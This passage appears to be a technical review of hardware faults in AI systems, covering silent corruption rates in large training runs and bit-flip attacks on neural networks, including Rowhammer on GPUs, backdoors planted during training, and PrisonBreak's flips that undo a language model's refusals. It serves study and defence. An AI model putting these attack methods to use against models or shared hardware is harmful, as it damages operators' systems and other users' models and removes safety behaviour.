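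Agüera y Arcas and colleagues express the silent error rate as about one per three million inferences, assuming one inference per second, and consider this likely to be acceptable. The risk increases with the time an answer takes, so a language-model answer that occupied one chip for a minute would have a risk of about 1 in 60,000, and a higher risk if it needed several chips. However, the tests stopped at the first significant error and did not measure accuracy, so some of these errors might have left the final answer unchanged.

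These results do not show how the errors would affect training, where the rate looks more worrying. A hypothetical training run on 10,000 such chips would have a silent error about every six minutes, the kind of rate that fault-injection studies use as a stress test. The beam also contained only protons, while cosmic rays in orbit include heavier nuclei.

Chips built to resist radiation are unlikely to solve the problem. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. The paper suggests managing temporary errors with error-correcting codes (ECC) or with detection and recovery. The codes alone would not be enough, because most of the silent errors in Google's test came from outside the main memory. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining ECC with repeated calculation, checkpoints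 and output checks.

### Defects and radiation compared

Google's proton results also allow a rough estimate for the ground. One silent error per 17 rad means that the chip behaves like a target of about 7.5 × 10^−9 square centimetres, in which every hit causes an error. If neutrons are about as harmful as protons, the expected rate at sea level is

13 × 7.5 × 10^−9 ≈ 10^−7 errors per hour

or one per chip in about 1,200 years. Ten thousand chips would together have one every six weeks or so. For comparison, Node 11 got nearly 3% of the values in its attention outputs wrong. A single defective machine can therefore produce more wrong values in one training step than radiation would cause in a large data centre over many years. In orbit, radiation is about 10,000 times as intense by the same estimate, and every chip is exposed to it, so even a system without a single defective machine would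 have regular errors.

Defects and radiation also call for different responses. On the ground, an operator can stop the errors from a defective chip by replacing it, although the chip may be hard to find because its faults depend on load and come in bursts. Replacing a chip after a particle strike doesn't help, because the chip isn't defective and the next strike will probably hit a different one. Technicians can't replace defective chips in orbit, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose launching spares instead.

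It is still unknown whether errors from defective chips or errors from radiation reduce accuracy more per error. The experiments on defective machines measured training, while the beam tests mostly measured the outputs of trained image networks, and there is no common scale for comparing a 0.17% rise in loss with a missed pedestrian.

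## What data centres and large training runs report

Ma and colleagues experimented on machines that had already failed a test, so their results show what a defective machine can do to a model, but not how common such machines are. Evidence on that comes from companies that run very large numbers of chips.

### Processors that miscalculate

The first large counts covered ordinary processors (CPUs), not AI chips. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta, describes a data store that was losing files. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size to check that it was greater than zero. For some non-empty files, the calculation returned 0, so the program skipped them, and the loss became apparent only when other software requested the data. The engineers traced the fault to one core of one CPU, which calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53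 as 0 instead of 156.

Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of CPUs with faults of this kind. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. In 2023, Shaobu Wang and colleagues at Alibaba studied more than a million CPUs and found that 3.61 in 10,000 were faulty. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 CPUs would contain about 36 defective ones.

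These figures give the share of processors that testers found faulty, not how often a faulty processor produces an error. They also depend on the tests, because a less demanding test would miss more of the defects that appear only at certain loads or temperatures.

For AI accelerators, most of the published evidence consists of incident counts from training runs.

### Loud failures

Most hardware failures in training stop the program or raise an error. The operator then has to replace the failed part and restart from the last checkpoint. This delays training but doesn't normally reduce the model's accuracy, because the restarted run repeats the lost steps.

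*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 job interruptions over 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unplanned, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPUs and their memory were the largest source. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

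Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, gives a simple way to estimate the cost of such failures. If a job saves a checkpoint every *C* minutes, a failure destroys *C*/2 minutes of work on average. With a restart time of *R* and a failure every *F* minutes, the share of time lost is

(*C*/2 + *R*) / *F*

A job that saves every 30 minutes, takes 15 minutes to restart and fails every three hours would lose an average of 30 minutes per failure, or a sixth of its time. Meta's run was interrupted every 2.8 hours but lost less than 10% of its time, an average of under 17 minutes per interruption.

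Meta's newer Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training runs for the Muse Wonder models, which included pretraining and reinforcement learning, averaged one interruption per 47,000 GPU hours (GPUs multiplied by hours run). Later fixes raised the average to more than 54,000. The Llama 3 figures work out to about 46,000 GPU hours per interruption, or 51,000 excluding planned interruptions. If Meta counted interruptions in the same way both times, the rate per GPU has barely changed, although the newer machines connect 72 GPUs so closely that they act as one accelerator.

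That design makes each failure more disruptive, so Meta keeps spare chips running. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a story in The Register, more than 11% of the accelerators in Prometheus have either failed or are on standby to replace one that fails. This figure mainly reflects Meta's choice of spare capacity rather than failures, because Meta uses only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each group at a time and holds the other eight (11.1%) in reserve.

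ServerNews also reports that interruptions fell from about 1,000 a day per 8,000 accelerators when the cluster was new to about 11 a day one year later. Lee and colleagues' figure of 47,000 GPU hours would mean about four a day for the same number of chips. The two figures probably cover different periods or different kinds of interruption, so combining them would be wrong.

### Silent corruption in training runs

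Silent corruption accounts for a very small share of recorded failures. Meta attributed six of the 419 unplanned interruptions in the Llama 3 run to it, or 1.4%, an average of one every nine days. Meta lists silent corruption among suspected hardware problems, so some of the six may be unconfirmed. The count also leaves out any corruption that didn't stop the job.

Google expected one such event every week or two when training its first Gemini models. The original passage, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Gemini a family of highly capable multimodal models training infrastructure*, bases this estimate on the scale of the run, not on a count of incidents.

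For the next generation but one, Google did publish a measurement. Google's Gemini Team (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, describes training on several groups of 8,960 tensor processing units. Whenever a step produced suspicious metrics, the system repeated it and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. The share of all steps with confirmed corruption was therefore

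0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015

or about one step in 6,700. Google gives no rate per hour, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind a Chinese language model, reports steps of about 20 seconds. At that pace, one step in 6,700 would be one every day and a half.

Google looked for corruption at individual steps, while Meta counted stopped jobs, so their figures don't show that Google's chips are worse than Meta's. One faulty chip could also corrupt several steps before Google removed it, although removing it usually took only a few minutes. On earlier large runs, finding a bad machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

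The other 94% of repeats were false alarms, triggered by odd training behaviour that faulty hardware had not caused. The repeats took little time, making up only a quarter of a percent of the steps. Obvious hardware failures took more. They interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour, and the chips spent 6.6% of the run not calculating, about half of it while the system reconfigured itself around failed parts.

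*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of incidents, covering 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months. The most common were errors from the GPU software, at 19,968. Only 148 incidents involved NaN values, which are the usual visible sign of silent corruption but can also come from faulty data or code. In a smaller sample of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, the engineers traced three NaN incidents to the infrastructure, which includes hardware and system software, and one to the user's code.

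NaN incidents are rare but slow to resolve. ByteDance's automated system took 71 minutes on average to deal with one, compared with about a minute and a half for a GPU software error. One faulty GPU made mistakes only intermittently and only with certain types of data, and finding it took more than eight hours of stress testing. Silent corruption, once noticed, therefore often takes longer to resolve than a failure that raises an explicit error.

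A hardware defect that might produce wrong numbers can instead make a program hang. In another ByteDance case, training stopped responding during an evaluation. The system removed six machines, and several days of tests showed that two of them had defective arithmetic cores.

Some companies describe the problem without giving a rate. Adept's account of its miscalculating machine concerns a single incident. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls silent corruption a significant risk to model quality and existing checks insufficient, but gives no counts. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) says that marginal defects can silently degrade a model. Google's Ironwood chip reruns a random sample of its calculations when idle, and this has repeatedly exposed defective chips that every other screening method had missed. The paper doesn't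 say how many, but the result means that counts based on the older methods were too low.

### From one chip to 100,000

A fault that is very rare on one chip becomes routine in a large cluster. The Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or about 29,500 GPU-months. It had six silent corruptions, about one per 5,000 GPU-months. At that rate, a single GPU would have one about every 400 years on average.

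For 100,000 GPUs at the same rate, the expected number of events per day is

100,000 × 0.0002 / 30 ≈ 0.67

or one every day and a half. The probability of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.0002/30)^100,000 ≈ 49%

A three-month run would have about 60. The same calculation for unplanned interruptions of all kinds gives much shorter intervals:

| GPUs | Time between unplanned interruptions | Time between detected silent corruptions |
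|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 days | 5 months |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 9 days |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1.5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The last row is roughly the size Meta plans for Prometheus. At 100,000 GPUs, losing 17 minutes at every interruption would waste more than half of the run. Large clusters avoid this by limiting how much of the training a failure stops. Prometheus trains several copies of a model at once, so a failure stops only one copy, while the others repeat the step and continue. During the Gemini 2.5 run, a local failure delayed training by tens of seconds, because training continued on the remaining chips.

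These estimates are rough. They are based on only six events, and sampling error alone means the true interval for 100,000 GPUs could be anywhere from about 16 hours to four days. Rates also differ between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, about six times as often as the table predicts. The calculation also assumes that chips fail independently and at a constant rate, but Wan and colleagues saw failures become more frequent late in long runs.

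A count of events also doesn't measure how much arithmetic was wrong, because one event might be a single bad value or a defective GPU that corrupted gradients for hours before anyone noticed.

### What the records can show about accuracy

The figures above include only detected corruption, and detection usually starts with a visible symptom. Google's system for Gemini 2.5 repeated only steps with suspicious metrics, so it would have missed errors too small to affect those metrics. It might also miss a permanent fault, because a chip that produces the same error both times gives matching results.

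Ma and colleagues point out that tests on idle machines can miss faults that begin in the middle of a months-long run. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the faulty machines at ByteDance. The true share may be lower because the comparison can't include undiscovered faults.

Companies also categorise failures differently. ByteDance's "implicit" failures include 5,506 jobs that stopped making progress. Most of those probably involved no wrong numbers, so adding them to Meta's six cases would greatly exaggerate how common silent corruption is. Even obvious failures can be hard to attribute to a cause. Vashishtha describes an automated system that halted a firmware update because too many machines seemed to have restarted badly, although those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them.

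The largest gap is that none of these companies has compared, in published work, a finished model trained through known corruption with the same model trained without it. That would require a second full run on clean hardware, and the 54 days of Llama 3 training alone used about 21 million GPU hours. The controlled comparisons on rejected machines were possible because the models were small and the runs were short.

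Nobody has publicly shown that an accidental hardware fault made a deployed model less accurate. There is some evidence that Llama 3 avoided severe damage, since Meta saw few loss spikes during training and never had to intervene to correct divergence. A smaller loss of accuracy is harder to rule out. In the *LLM-PRISM* experiments, some models with nearly normal perplexity still did worse on language tests. A company that saw a similar drop in a new model would have little reason to suspect a chip before the data or training settings.

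## Simulated attacks that choose which bits to corrupt

Researchers who study attacks choose which bits to corrupt and can test the model before and after, so they can measure the loss of accuracy that data-centre records leave out. Most of them simulate the attack in software instead of corrupting physical memory. They search a copy of the model for bits that would reduce its accuracy if changed, change those bits and measure the accuracy again.

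### How a search ranks bits

Testing every possible flip would take too long. An 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 93.5 million bits of weights, which form more than four quadrillion pairs. Attackers use the gradient as a shortcut. Training uses it to lower the loss, while an attacker uses it to find flips that raise the loss. If a flip changes a weight *w* by Δ*w*, the loss *L* changes by roughly

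|Δ*L*| ≈ |∂*L*/∂*w*| × |Δ*w*|

A bit ranks high if the loss is sensitive to its weight and flipping the bit changes that weight a lot. Within an 8-bit integer weight, the top bit always ranks highest because flipping it changes the weight the most.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) turned this ranking into a repeated search. In each round, their program tries flipping the highest-ranked bit in each layer, one at a time, and keeps the flip that raises the loss most. It then recalculates the gradients for the damaged model before the next round. The trial flips are necessary because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and flipping a top bit changes a weight a lot.

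The search takes the best step each time without looking ahead, so a smaller set of bits might do the same damage. The number of flips it finds is therefore an upper limit on what a well-informed attacker would need.

### Single flips in floating-point weights

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) looked for the most accuracy that flipping one bit could remove from each of 19 image classifiers with floating-point weights. Most of the classifiers had at least one weight where flipping a single bit removed more than 90% of the accuracy. They estimated that in large models, 40% to 50% of the weights had a bit that would remove more than 10% of the accuracy if it alone were flipped.

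A figure near half makes sense because when a flip enlarges a negative weight, the next ReLU usually sets the result to zero.

An attacker hardly needs to search for which bits to flip in a floating-point model. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to stop a floating-point ResNet-18 from working. They therefore focused on integer weights, whose range is limited.

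### Thirteen chosen flips and a hundred random ones

In the 8-bit ResNet-18, the search needed 13 bit flips to reduce accuracy on the thousand-class ImageNet test from 69.5% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The original floating-point model had an accuracy of 69.8%.

Bit position alone can't explain why the attack does more damage than random flips. The attack favours a weight's top bit, where a flip makes the largest change, while random flips can hit any of the eight bits. But 100 random flips include 12 or 13 top-bit flips on average, about as many flips as the attack made in total. Most of the attack's advantage must therefore come from picking the right weights and combining flips that reinforce one another.

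The experiment doesn't measure how many random flips would match the 13 chosen ones, because it stopped at 100. In one place, the paper gives the loss from those 100 flips as 0.6 points. If every further hundred caused the same loss, it would take more than 11,000 random flips to match the chosen ones, nearly 900 times as many. This is only a guide to the scale, because damage rarely adds up so evenly.

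The figure of 13 is also approximate, since it is the median of five trials, each using a different random sample of images to calculate the gradients. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *ZeBRA*, repeated the search on ResNet-18 with 50 random seeds and needed between 5 and 15 flips, about 8 on average. On CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes, 26% of their trials failed to ruin the model within 50 flips, whereas all 60 of the original trials on that test had succeeded. This may be partly because Park and colleagues aimed for an accuracy of 10%, while Rakin and colleagues counted anything below 11% as success.

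The comparison is therefore fair as a test of accidental faults against a fully informed attacker in a model with integer weights, but applying it to floating-point models would be misleading. If Hong and colleagues' estimate holds for a 32-bit ResNet-18, about one random flip in 70 would do serious harm. At that rate, 100 random flips would probably do serious harm, and even 50 would have a better than even chance of doing so.

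A single flip can also be enough when the weights are integers. Park and colleagues could sometimes ruin MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, by flipping one bit in an 8-bit weight. Its layers process each channel of numbers separately and then mix the channels, so oversized values in one channel affect everything computed after it.

The damage from a flip also depends on which layer it is in. When Rakin and colleagues confined the search to the first layer of VGG16, another classifier, 20 flips reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%, compared with 84.6% when they confined the search to the last layer. They suggest that an early error grows as it passes through later layers, but add that this may not hold for networks with residual connections, where the search spread its flips more evenly across layers.

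### Attacks that destroy a language model's accuracy

Recalculating the gradients after every flip takes a lot of memory in a model with billions of weights. *AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) first narrows the search to a small set of sensitive weights. An evolutionary algorithm called GenBFA then generates many combinations of flips, keeps the most harmful and recombines them. Three flips in an 8-bit Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters reduced its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 67.3% to zero.

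*SBFA* reduced the number of corrupted bits to one. It scores a weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change that keeps the weight within its layer's normal range. It then tests the 100 highest-ranked candidates on real questions and keeps the most damaging one. The search can skip any weight whose gradient is too small to make the list, so it calculated only 15,569 scores for a 14-billion-parameter model. The whole search took 18 minutes on one GPU.

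In bfloat16, flipping one bit was enough to reduce the MMLU accuracy of each of the seven models tested to 0%, from between 53% and 77%. When only 8-bit integer weights could be flipped, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. Common 8-bit software keeps some values, such as those used in normalisation, in floating point. When the search also included these values, one flip was enough in all cases.

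These are the best results from three runs, and each score is based on only 100 questions. Reporting the best run is reasonable for an attack, since an attacker can test flips on a copy of the model and use only the one that worked, but it would be misleading for accidental faults.

A score of zero is also worse than guessing, which would give about 25% on MMLU. The damaged models had probably stopped giving valid answers, so users would notice quickly. The models hadn't necessarily lost all their knowledge. Two models damaged with bits chosen using MMLU also scored 0% on school mathematics, but they still scored 32% and 41% on easy science questions, down from 79% and 83%.

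*SBFA* has no control group of random flips, but earlier experiments allow a rough comparison. In Ko and colleagues' tests on a bfloat16 Llama model, the rate of collapse implies that about 160 random flips would have an even chance of ruining it. The 8-bit OPT-125M model that Liu and Chen scanned would take about 2.6 million. A single well-chosen flip can ruin either model, so choosing the bit reduces the number of flips needed by a factor of roughly 160 in the first case and millions in the second. The models and the definitions of collapse differ, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap between the two factors.

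Bit flips that make a model produce gibberish reveal the attack. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) criticises GenBFA for this and searches for flips that make answers wrong but keep the language fluent. Its search penalises both the important words of the correct answer and unnatural text. In a later comparison by other researchers, three language models scored 0% to 13% on reading, mathematics and trivia questions after 50 such flips. A user reading one plausible answer might not notice the damage, though an operator who measured accuracy would see it at once.

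### Bits chosen on one model that damage another

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, contain a publicly available language model that their developers have trained further. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested whether bit flips that harm the public model also harm the models built on it. They used five existing selection methods to pick 64 bits each in three language models. Using 8-bit versions of the models, they then flipped each bit individually in the language model and in three vision-language models based on it.

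The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, whose corruption cut a model's accuracy by at least half. The first figure in each cell is for the language model and the second is for the vision-language models.

| Method that chose the bits | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AttentionBreaker* | 1 / 64 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 62–63 |
| Rakin and colleagues | 0 / 2 | 3 / 5–6 | 44 / 33–46 |
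| Galil and colleagues, sign bits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

For Llama-2, the bits seem to do far more harm in the vision-language models than in the model that the researchers searched, but much of this difference probably comes from the tests. The language models answered questions with four options, where guessing scores about 25%. Llama-2-7B scored only 47.1% before any flip, so a complete collapse to guessing would cut its score by only 47%. The vision-language models had to produce their own answers, so a collapsed model could score close to zero. Perplexity results support this explanation, since 61 of the 64 *AttentionBreaker* bits raised Llama-2's perplexity from 8.4 to above 1,000.

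The bits transfer, at least for Llama-2 and Mistral. Further training seems to change the weights too little to move the weak points. Gemma was less vulnerable overall, although Rakin's method still found a few damaging bits in it. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in the models' most extreme activations are part of the reason, which would fit Liu and Chen's findings on OPT-125M.

Accuracy didn't measure all of the damage. At least 14 of the bits that Rakin's method chose in Llama-2 reduced its accuracy by less than 10% when corrupted, yet the model gave the same answer to more than half of the questions, usually "A".

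### Attacks that change selected answers

A targeted attack is meant to change the model's responses to particular inputs without changing its responses to others. Some earlier attacks on image classifiers worked this way, including the Targeted Bit Trojan of 2020, which flipped bits so that a classifier would output the attacker's chosen class whenever an image contained a particular pattern. PrisonBreak used fewer than 25 bit flips to make language models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

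*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) targets individual facts. It reuses the ranking from *SBFA*, an earlier attack by the same three researchers, but searches for bit flips that raise the probability of a chosen false answer. It also tests each candidate flip on unrelated questions or text and penalizes any that harm the model's performance there.

The attack targeted two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the highest mountain in the world. Afterward, the models answered with another president, such as John Adams, and with Mount Chimborazo. Changing both answers took between 3 and 14 bit flips, depending on the model and number format. These false answers were already fairly probable outputs before the attack. Making one model answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" instead took 32 flips and did more damage to other answers.

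The main search used only the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. An attacker who wants to destroy a model often does better by targeting layers near the start. In one Llama model, many of the bits that *SBFA* found could ruin the model were in one of the first layers, although in a Gemma model they were concentrated in deeper layers.

Guo and colleagues report that performance on unrelated tasks stayed high, but they give no scores for the models before the attack, and their own results give some reason to doubt the claim. The table compares 8-bit models after this attack with the same models after PrisonBreak.

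| Model | Trivia score after PrisonBreak | Trivia score after *TFL* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71% | 52% |

If the tests were the same in both cases, the undamaged models probably scored at least about as well as the PrisonBreak ones, which would mean the targeted attack lowered scores on factual questions by around 20 points or more. Models under the targeted attack did better on reading and, for two of the three, on mathematics. Raising the score of a name in the final layer may make the model more likely to use that name in other factual answers. The experiment shows that a few bit flips can replace a chosen answer without ruining the model, but not that average accuracy stays intact.

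*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted attacks to agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out tasks. The attack searches for bits to flip so that a trigger in the input produces an output the attacker wants. That output could lead the agent to take a wrong action, which might do harm before anyone reads the text.

### What the attacker must know

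Nearly all these attacks require the exact weights. An attacker who has the weights and some suitable inputs can calculate the gradients.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Data used | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | Weights | 128 or 256 images | Destroy accuracy |
| Park and colleagues | Weights and normalisation statistics | None | Destroy accuracy |
| *AttentionBreaker* | Weights | Sample text | Destroy accuracy |
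| *SBFA* | Weights | 200 sample questions | Destroy accuracy |
| Guo and colleagues | Weights | Target questions and unrelated examples | Change chosen answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights of the public model and its identity as the target's base | Public text, or none | Destroy accuracy |

Park and colleagues generate artificial images instead of using real ones. Normalisation layers store the average and spread of the values they normally receive, and the program adjusts random images until they produce a similar average and spread. The attack was less effective when it also used artificial images to measure its success. ResNet-18 then kept an average accuracy of 8.4%, because the search stopped too early in some trials. *Ghosting Your LLM* (2025) describes an attack on language models that needs neither gradients nor data, so it also avoids the large amount of memory that calculating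 gradients requires.

An attacker who needs to know a model's weights can get them easily if the developer publishes them. Keeping the weights private helps, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it helps much less if the private model was made by further training a public one.

### Malicious faults during training

The effects of a fault during training can be saved in the model, so an attacker can use such faults to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.

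In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) simulated an attack during the training of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. While the network trained on images of one chosen digit, such as 8, the simulated faults forced some of its neurons to output zero. The network learned to associate zero output from those neurons with an 8. After training, the attacker could calculate other images that made the same neurons output zero, and the network usually classified them as an 8 without any further fault. Many of these images looked like noisy computer icons rather than digits.

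The researchers trained 100 networks in this way, varying the digit and the number of faulty neurons, and injected faults for half of the chosen digit's training images. Accuracy on ordinary images ranged from 96.9% to 98%, compared with about 97.3% for a network trained without faults, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. Across this type of network and a second type, 60% to 100% of the attacker's images worked when the faults affected as few as 25 neurons.

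The attacker must see which training image the chip is processing, inject faults at the right moments and later learn some of the finished weights. The number of faults also makes the attack difficult. The training set has about 6,000 images of each digit, so silencing 25 neurons for half the images of one digit takes about 75,000 precisely timed faults in every pass through the data, unless one fault can silence several neurons. Breier and colleagues replaced the values in software and did not attempt the attack on a chip.

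Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVenom*, needed far fewer faults because they flipped bits in stored weights while a victim was fine-tuning a known model. Further training could undo these changes, so the attackers first practised on similar models of their own and selected flips whose effect lasted. They repeated the flips in several rounds to strengthen the backdoor. Fewer than 50 flips in total made the model assign images containing the trigger to the attackers' chosen class about 98% of the time on average. By contrast, Altenbernd and colleagues found that the effects of random flips at low rates mostly fade during training.

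### One bad worker in a distributed run

In distributed computing, a Byzantine worker is a machine that may send any values at all, whether because it is broken or because an attacker controls it. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to training neural networks in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. Their definition covers both accidents and attacks, so a method that tolerates any Byzantine worker tolerates both.

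A plain average does not tolerate even one. Suppose *n* − 1 honest workers send gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₙ₋₁, and the attacker wants the average to equal some target *t*. The bad worker sends

*b* = *n* × *t* − (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ₋₁)

and the average becomes

(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ₋₁ + *b*) / *n* = *t*

A single malicious worker can cancel out the honest gradients completely. Suppose 999 of 1,000 workers send a gradient of 0.001 for some weight, and the attacker wants the average to be −0.001. The malicious worker has to send −1.999, which is an ordinary value in any floating-point format. Averaging divides an accidental error by the number of workers, but an attacker can multiply the error by the same number in advance. Clipping the averaged gradient limits the size of the step, but the attacker still controls its direction.

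The bad worker needs the sum of the other gradients to hit the target exactly. A rough estimate would still give it a lot of influence, and it can wreck the training run by sending any enormous value.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that compares every worker's gradient with the others and uses the one closest to its nearest neighbours, so a gradient far from the rest has no effect. To tolerate *f* Byzantine workers, Krum needs more than 2*f* + 2 workers. In their experiments on spam filtering and handwritten digits, with a third of the workers hostile, averaging failed but Krum still trained a working model.

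Krum is inefficient in a large training run. It uses one worker's gradient and discards the others, which loses most of the benefit of having many workers. It also needs every gradient separately, whereas ordinary systems can add gradients together as they cross the network. For a model with eight billion parameters and 1,000 workers, the separate gradients would take up about 16 terabytes in a 16-bit format.

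Krum would probably miss most of the defects that Ma and colleagues measured. The gradient errors on their defective machines never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient, and two healthy workers are likely to differ by more than that because they process different data. A careful attacker could also stay within this normal variation. Krum limits how far one worker can shift the model in a single step, but small shifts in the same direction can add up over many steps.

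A Byzantine worker is also a much stronger opponent than an attacker who can flip only a few bits. The algebra above assumes control over every number the worker sends, which a Rowhammer attacker would not normally have. Results about Byzantine workers therefore describe the worst case for a single machine, whatever the cause of its errors.

### Whether the chosen bit can flip

Most of these simulations assume that an attacker can flip any bit. Rakin and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that Rowhammer can flip a bit at any address, and Wang and colleagues explicitly leave out how the bits would be physically flipped. Guo and colleagues examined the memory of an older computer with two 4 GB modules and found about 5.5 million bits that Rowhammer could flip. If that count covers both modules, about one bit in 12,500 can be flipped. About half of those flip only from 0 to 1 and the rest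 only from 1 to 0, so the chance that an attacker can flip a particular bit at a fixed location in the needed direction is roughly 1 in 25,000.

At that rate, an attack that needs 13 particular bits has no realistic chance if the attacker cannot influence where the weights are stored in memory. An attack that needs any one of several bits is more likely to succeed. *SBFA* found 52 bits in one Llama model that could each push its MMLU score below the level of random guessing, which would give the attacker about a 1 in 480 chance that at least one could be flipped. Guo and colleagues' attacker improves these odds by influencing where the weights are stored, which requires running a program on the same machine. But their test computer had only half the memory that an eight-billion-parameter model needs in bfloat16, and the accuracy figures come from searches on a separate GPU server.

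DeepHammer, a 2020 attack on real memory, searched only the bits that the hardware could flip. An attack limited in this way has fewer bits to choose from, so it may need more flips than the simulated attacks did.

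## Attacks carried out on real memory and chips

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) reports the first attack on physical memory that ruined models with 8-bit integer weights. Rakin and Fan had published the attack's bit search a year earlier in *Bit-Flip Attack*.

### Quantised models in ordinary computer memory

The researchers first tested a computer's memory to find the cells that Rowhammer could flip and the direction of each flip. They then searched the model for bits that would damage it if flipped, considering only those that could end up on a suitable cell. Finally, they flipped those bits while the model was in service.

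The tests covered 12 network designs and four datasets for image classification and speech recognition. Flipping between 2 and 24 bits took minutes and reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing. The simulated search had needed 13 flips for an 8-bit ResNet-18, so being limited to real memory cells doesn't seem to have made the attack much harder, although the models and datasets differ. A model usually has many sets of bits that would ruin it if flipped, so if one set can't be flipped in memory, the search can look for another.

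Random flips again did little. In an 8-bit ResNet-20, 100 of them lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

Rowhammer can also flip cells that the attacker did not intend to flip. Yao and colleagues found that these extra flips reduced the damage, so the attack had to flip exactly the chosen bits. A likely reason is that the search selects a combination of flips for being unusually harmful, so almost any other combination, including the same bits plus a few more, will do less harm. Extra flips also can't do much further damage to a model that is already guessing, because it has hardly any accuracy left to lose.

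The attacker in this experiment runs an ordinary program on the same machine, knows the model's weights and can read the file that contains them. The researchers consider this realistic because many services use published models.

### Eight flips on a graphics card

DeepHammer attacked the memory of an ordinary processor. In July 2025, Lin and colleagues published GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They tested three Nvidia cards and found eight flipped bits on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found none on the A100, a data-centre card, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

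The eight flips came from four of the card's 384 memory banks, after about 30 hours of testing per bank. The researchers could not determine why the other two cards showed no flips. The RTX 3080 uses different GDDR6 chips, which may withstand more accesses. The A100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a different structure and may have different defences. Its memory chips also correct errors internally, which could have hidden single flips.

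In the attack on models, the attacker and the victim took turns on the same A6000, with ECC off. Without needing to know the weights, the attacker could influence where the victim's model was stored, and so place it over a weak memory cell. The cell's position determined which bit of a weight would flip, but the affected weight was left to chance.

The victim ran five well-known image classifiers with FP16 weights. The table gives their average top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's top prediction was correct) after a bit flip in each of four memory cells.

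| Bit that flipped | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.26% |
| Top exponent bit (first cell) | 0.08% |
| Top exponent bit (second cell) | 0.09% |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 71.24% |
| Seventh-lowest mantissa bit | 71.24% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each with the flip in a different weight. The 50 attempts took about half an hour. A single attempt often did much less. For the first cell in the table, the worst loss after two attempts averaged 20% of the original accuracy, and it passed 99% after eight. The exponent figures therefore overstate the expected harm from one flip. For the mantissa bits, even the most harmful of the 50 attempts changed almost nothing, which strengthens that finding.

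The attack did not work on models with 32-bit weights, because none of the weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit in that format. Lin and colleagues expect that testing more of the memory would turn up a suitable cell. ECC would have corrected all eight flips, since no two were close together.

### From one flip to control of the machine

Three attacks published in 2026 instead used bit flips on GPUs to bypass memory access controls. A GPU's memory holds page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. An attacker who flips the right bit in their own page table can give their program access to everything on the GPU, including other users' models.

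In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this access to reduce accuracy without changing a model's weights. They disabled a single instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix calculations. They found the instruction in less than two hours by testing changes on one classifier, AlexNet. The same change also ruined the accuracy of four other classifiers.

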